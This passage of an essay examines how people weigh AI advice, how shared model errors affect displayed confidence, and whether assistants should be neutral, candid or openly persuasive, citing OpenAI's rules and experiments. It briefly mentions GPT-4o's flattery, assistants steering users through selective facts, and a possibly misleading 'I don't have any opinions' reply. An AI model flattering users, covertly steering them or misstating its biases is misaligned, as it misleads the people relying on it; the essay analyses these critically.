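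Displaying each adviser's accuracy did not by itself lead people to weigh advice properly. In the second experiment by Zhong and colleagues, participants who saw accuracy charts still gave all the advice too little weight. When three AI clinicians (each 65% accurate) supported a diagnosis and a human clinician and a symptom (each 55% accurate) pointed against it, the diagnosis was 81% likely to be right, but participants were only about 59% confident in it.

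People may find it hard to combine five percentages in their heads. A program could do the calculation and display the 81%. But this figure assumes that the three AI clinicians make their mistakes independently. If they always made the same mistakes, they would count as one clinician, and the probability would be only 55%:

Independent: (0.65/0.35)³ / (0.55/0.45)² = 4.3, or 81%

Identical: (0.65/0.35) / (0.55/0.45)² = 1.2, or 55%

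An interface that shows how accurate the advisers are, but not whether they are independent, could make people overconfident. The sources in the experiment were independent, so participants should have trusted the advice more, but their reluctance would have been close to correct if the sources had been three copies of the same model. The best display would probably be a single probability that already accounts for shared errors, although a developer would need data on how often the models fail together.

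Chat assistants rarely give figures for how reliable their answers are. In its October 2025 rules, OpenAI told its assistant to express doubt in ordinary language, such as "I think" or "I'm not sure", and to avoid percentages unless asked. This makes conversation more natural, but "I think" could mean 60% certainty to one reader and 90% to another. For a medical or financial decision, a tested accuracy figure would be more useful, if it applied to that kind of question.

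### Neutrality, candour and influence for good ends

People who accept that machines can influence users still disagree about what an assistant should do with that influence. Some think it should not let its own wishes affect the user's choice. OpenAI took roughly this position when it wrote that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

The best argument for neutrality is that a chatbot can express the same hope to everyone, while a person's friends have different hopes that partly cancel out. If 500 million people each made one decision a week with a chatbot's help, and its stated preference changed one decision in a thousand, it would push 500,000 decisions a week in the same direction. An experiment with a few hundred people could never detect an effect so small. Users also cannot tell whether the preference came from an accident of training, like GPT-4o's flattery,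 or from a company that profits from it.

Critics of neutrality reply that every answer has some influence. An assistant has to choose which facts to mention and in what order, so it can favour one option without stating a preference. OpenAI accepted part of this objection, describing a refusal to discuss a polarising topic as itself "a form of agenda". Banning assistants from stating wishes would remove the most visible kind of influence, but it would not address the selection of facts, for which there is better evidence of influence. This is a good reason to add rules about how assistants select facts, but it does not make their stated wishes more useful.

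Supporters of candour also argue that hiding a view can mislead. Suppose someone asks about putting their savings into a friend's restaurant, and the assistant's analysis suggests that the investment will probably fail. If the assistant lists four advantages and four disadvantages in an even tone, the user may conclude that the decision is close. Under OpenAI's honesty rule, an assistant lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. Stating a view also lets people allow for the assistant's leaning, which they can't do if they don't know about it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users who know how often a chatbot endorses bad plans can discount its endorsement.

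People may adopt an assistant's stated view without examining it. In the bridge dilemma studied by Krügel and colleagues, one sentence of advice from ChatGPT reversed the majority's verdict. Participants could not have used a record of accuracy to judge that advice. It is therefore riskier for an assistant to be candid about a moral question than about a restaurant's finances, where the user can ask for the figures and check them.

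Much of the dispute disappears if assistants treat assessments and wishes differently. "This will probably lose money, because the rent is half the expected revenue" is an assessment, and the user can check whether it is right. If the assistant says "I'd be so disappointed if you did this", the user has nothing to check. An assistant can be candid by sharing the assessment without expressing disappointment. Expressing disappointment may even make it less candid, since nobody can yet verify whether such a statement describes anything in the model.

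Requests for a verdict are harder to handle. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they are not sure they like their boyfriend any more and asks whether to break up with him. The approved reply says that only the user can decide, and asks when things started to change. The rejected reply tells them to end it. The assistant has only two sentences to go on, so an honest assessment at that point would be that it cannot tell. Defenders of candour might object that a good friend would answer, but a friend knows both people. If the user later described months of threats, honesty would require a much more direct answer.

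OpenAI's approach to contested political and moral questions is less satisfactory. When a user asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action, one approved reply begins "I don't have any opinions on that". If tests showed that the model consistently favoured one side, that opening would be misleading, however balanced the rest of the reply. A more candid answer would be that the model is meant to present both sides but may subtly favour one. OpenAI has argued since February 2025 that AI should let people explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions, and users can do this better if they know what bias to look for.

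Others would use social influence openly for ends that people have agreed to, such as better health or saving energy, which Ham and Midden's robot cat encouraged by showing disapproval. People already pay personal trainers to express disappointment when they fall short. A strict rule against expressed feelings would prevent an app from offering similar help, even to someone who had asked it to complain whenever they skip a run. Persuasion on request also fits OpenAI's October 2025 rules, under which an assistant should argue with a user who writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind."

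The usual objection to assistants that steer users toward good ends is that somebody has to decide which ends are good. OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative, because the company would then be judging moral questions for everyone. This is a strong objection to an assistant that decides for itself to make its users greener or healthier. It is much weaker when the user has set the goal, can see how the app will pursue it, and can stop at any time.

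It matters whether the worker, and not just the employer, has agreed to an assistant's goals. An employer might install a wellness assistant and describe its goals as shared, but a worker who finds it awkward to refuse has not really chosen them. Liel and Zalmanson's online workers felt uncomfortable disagreeing with an AI, and the same discomfort could make a worker accept the assistant in the first place. A developer could leave the social pressure off by default, let each worker turn it on privately, and keep the employer from seeing who declined.

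A user who agrees to a goal has not agreed to every method of reaching it. A health app could copy Sasaki and Inaba's experiment by scripting a sceptical companion that always gives in. A user who wants to eat better might still object if they learned that the developer had planned the companion's change of mind. Ham and Midden's robot avoided this problem because its disapproval depended on how much energy the person had used.
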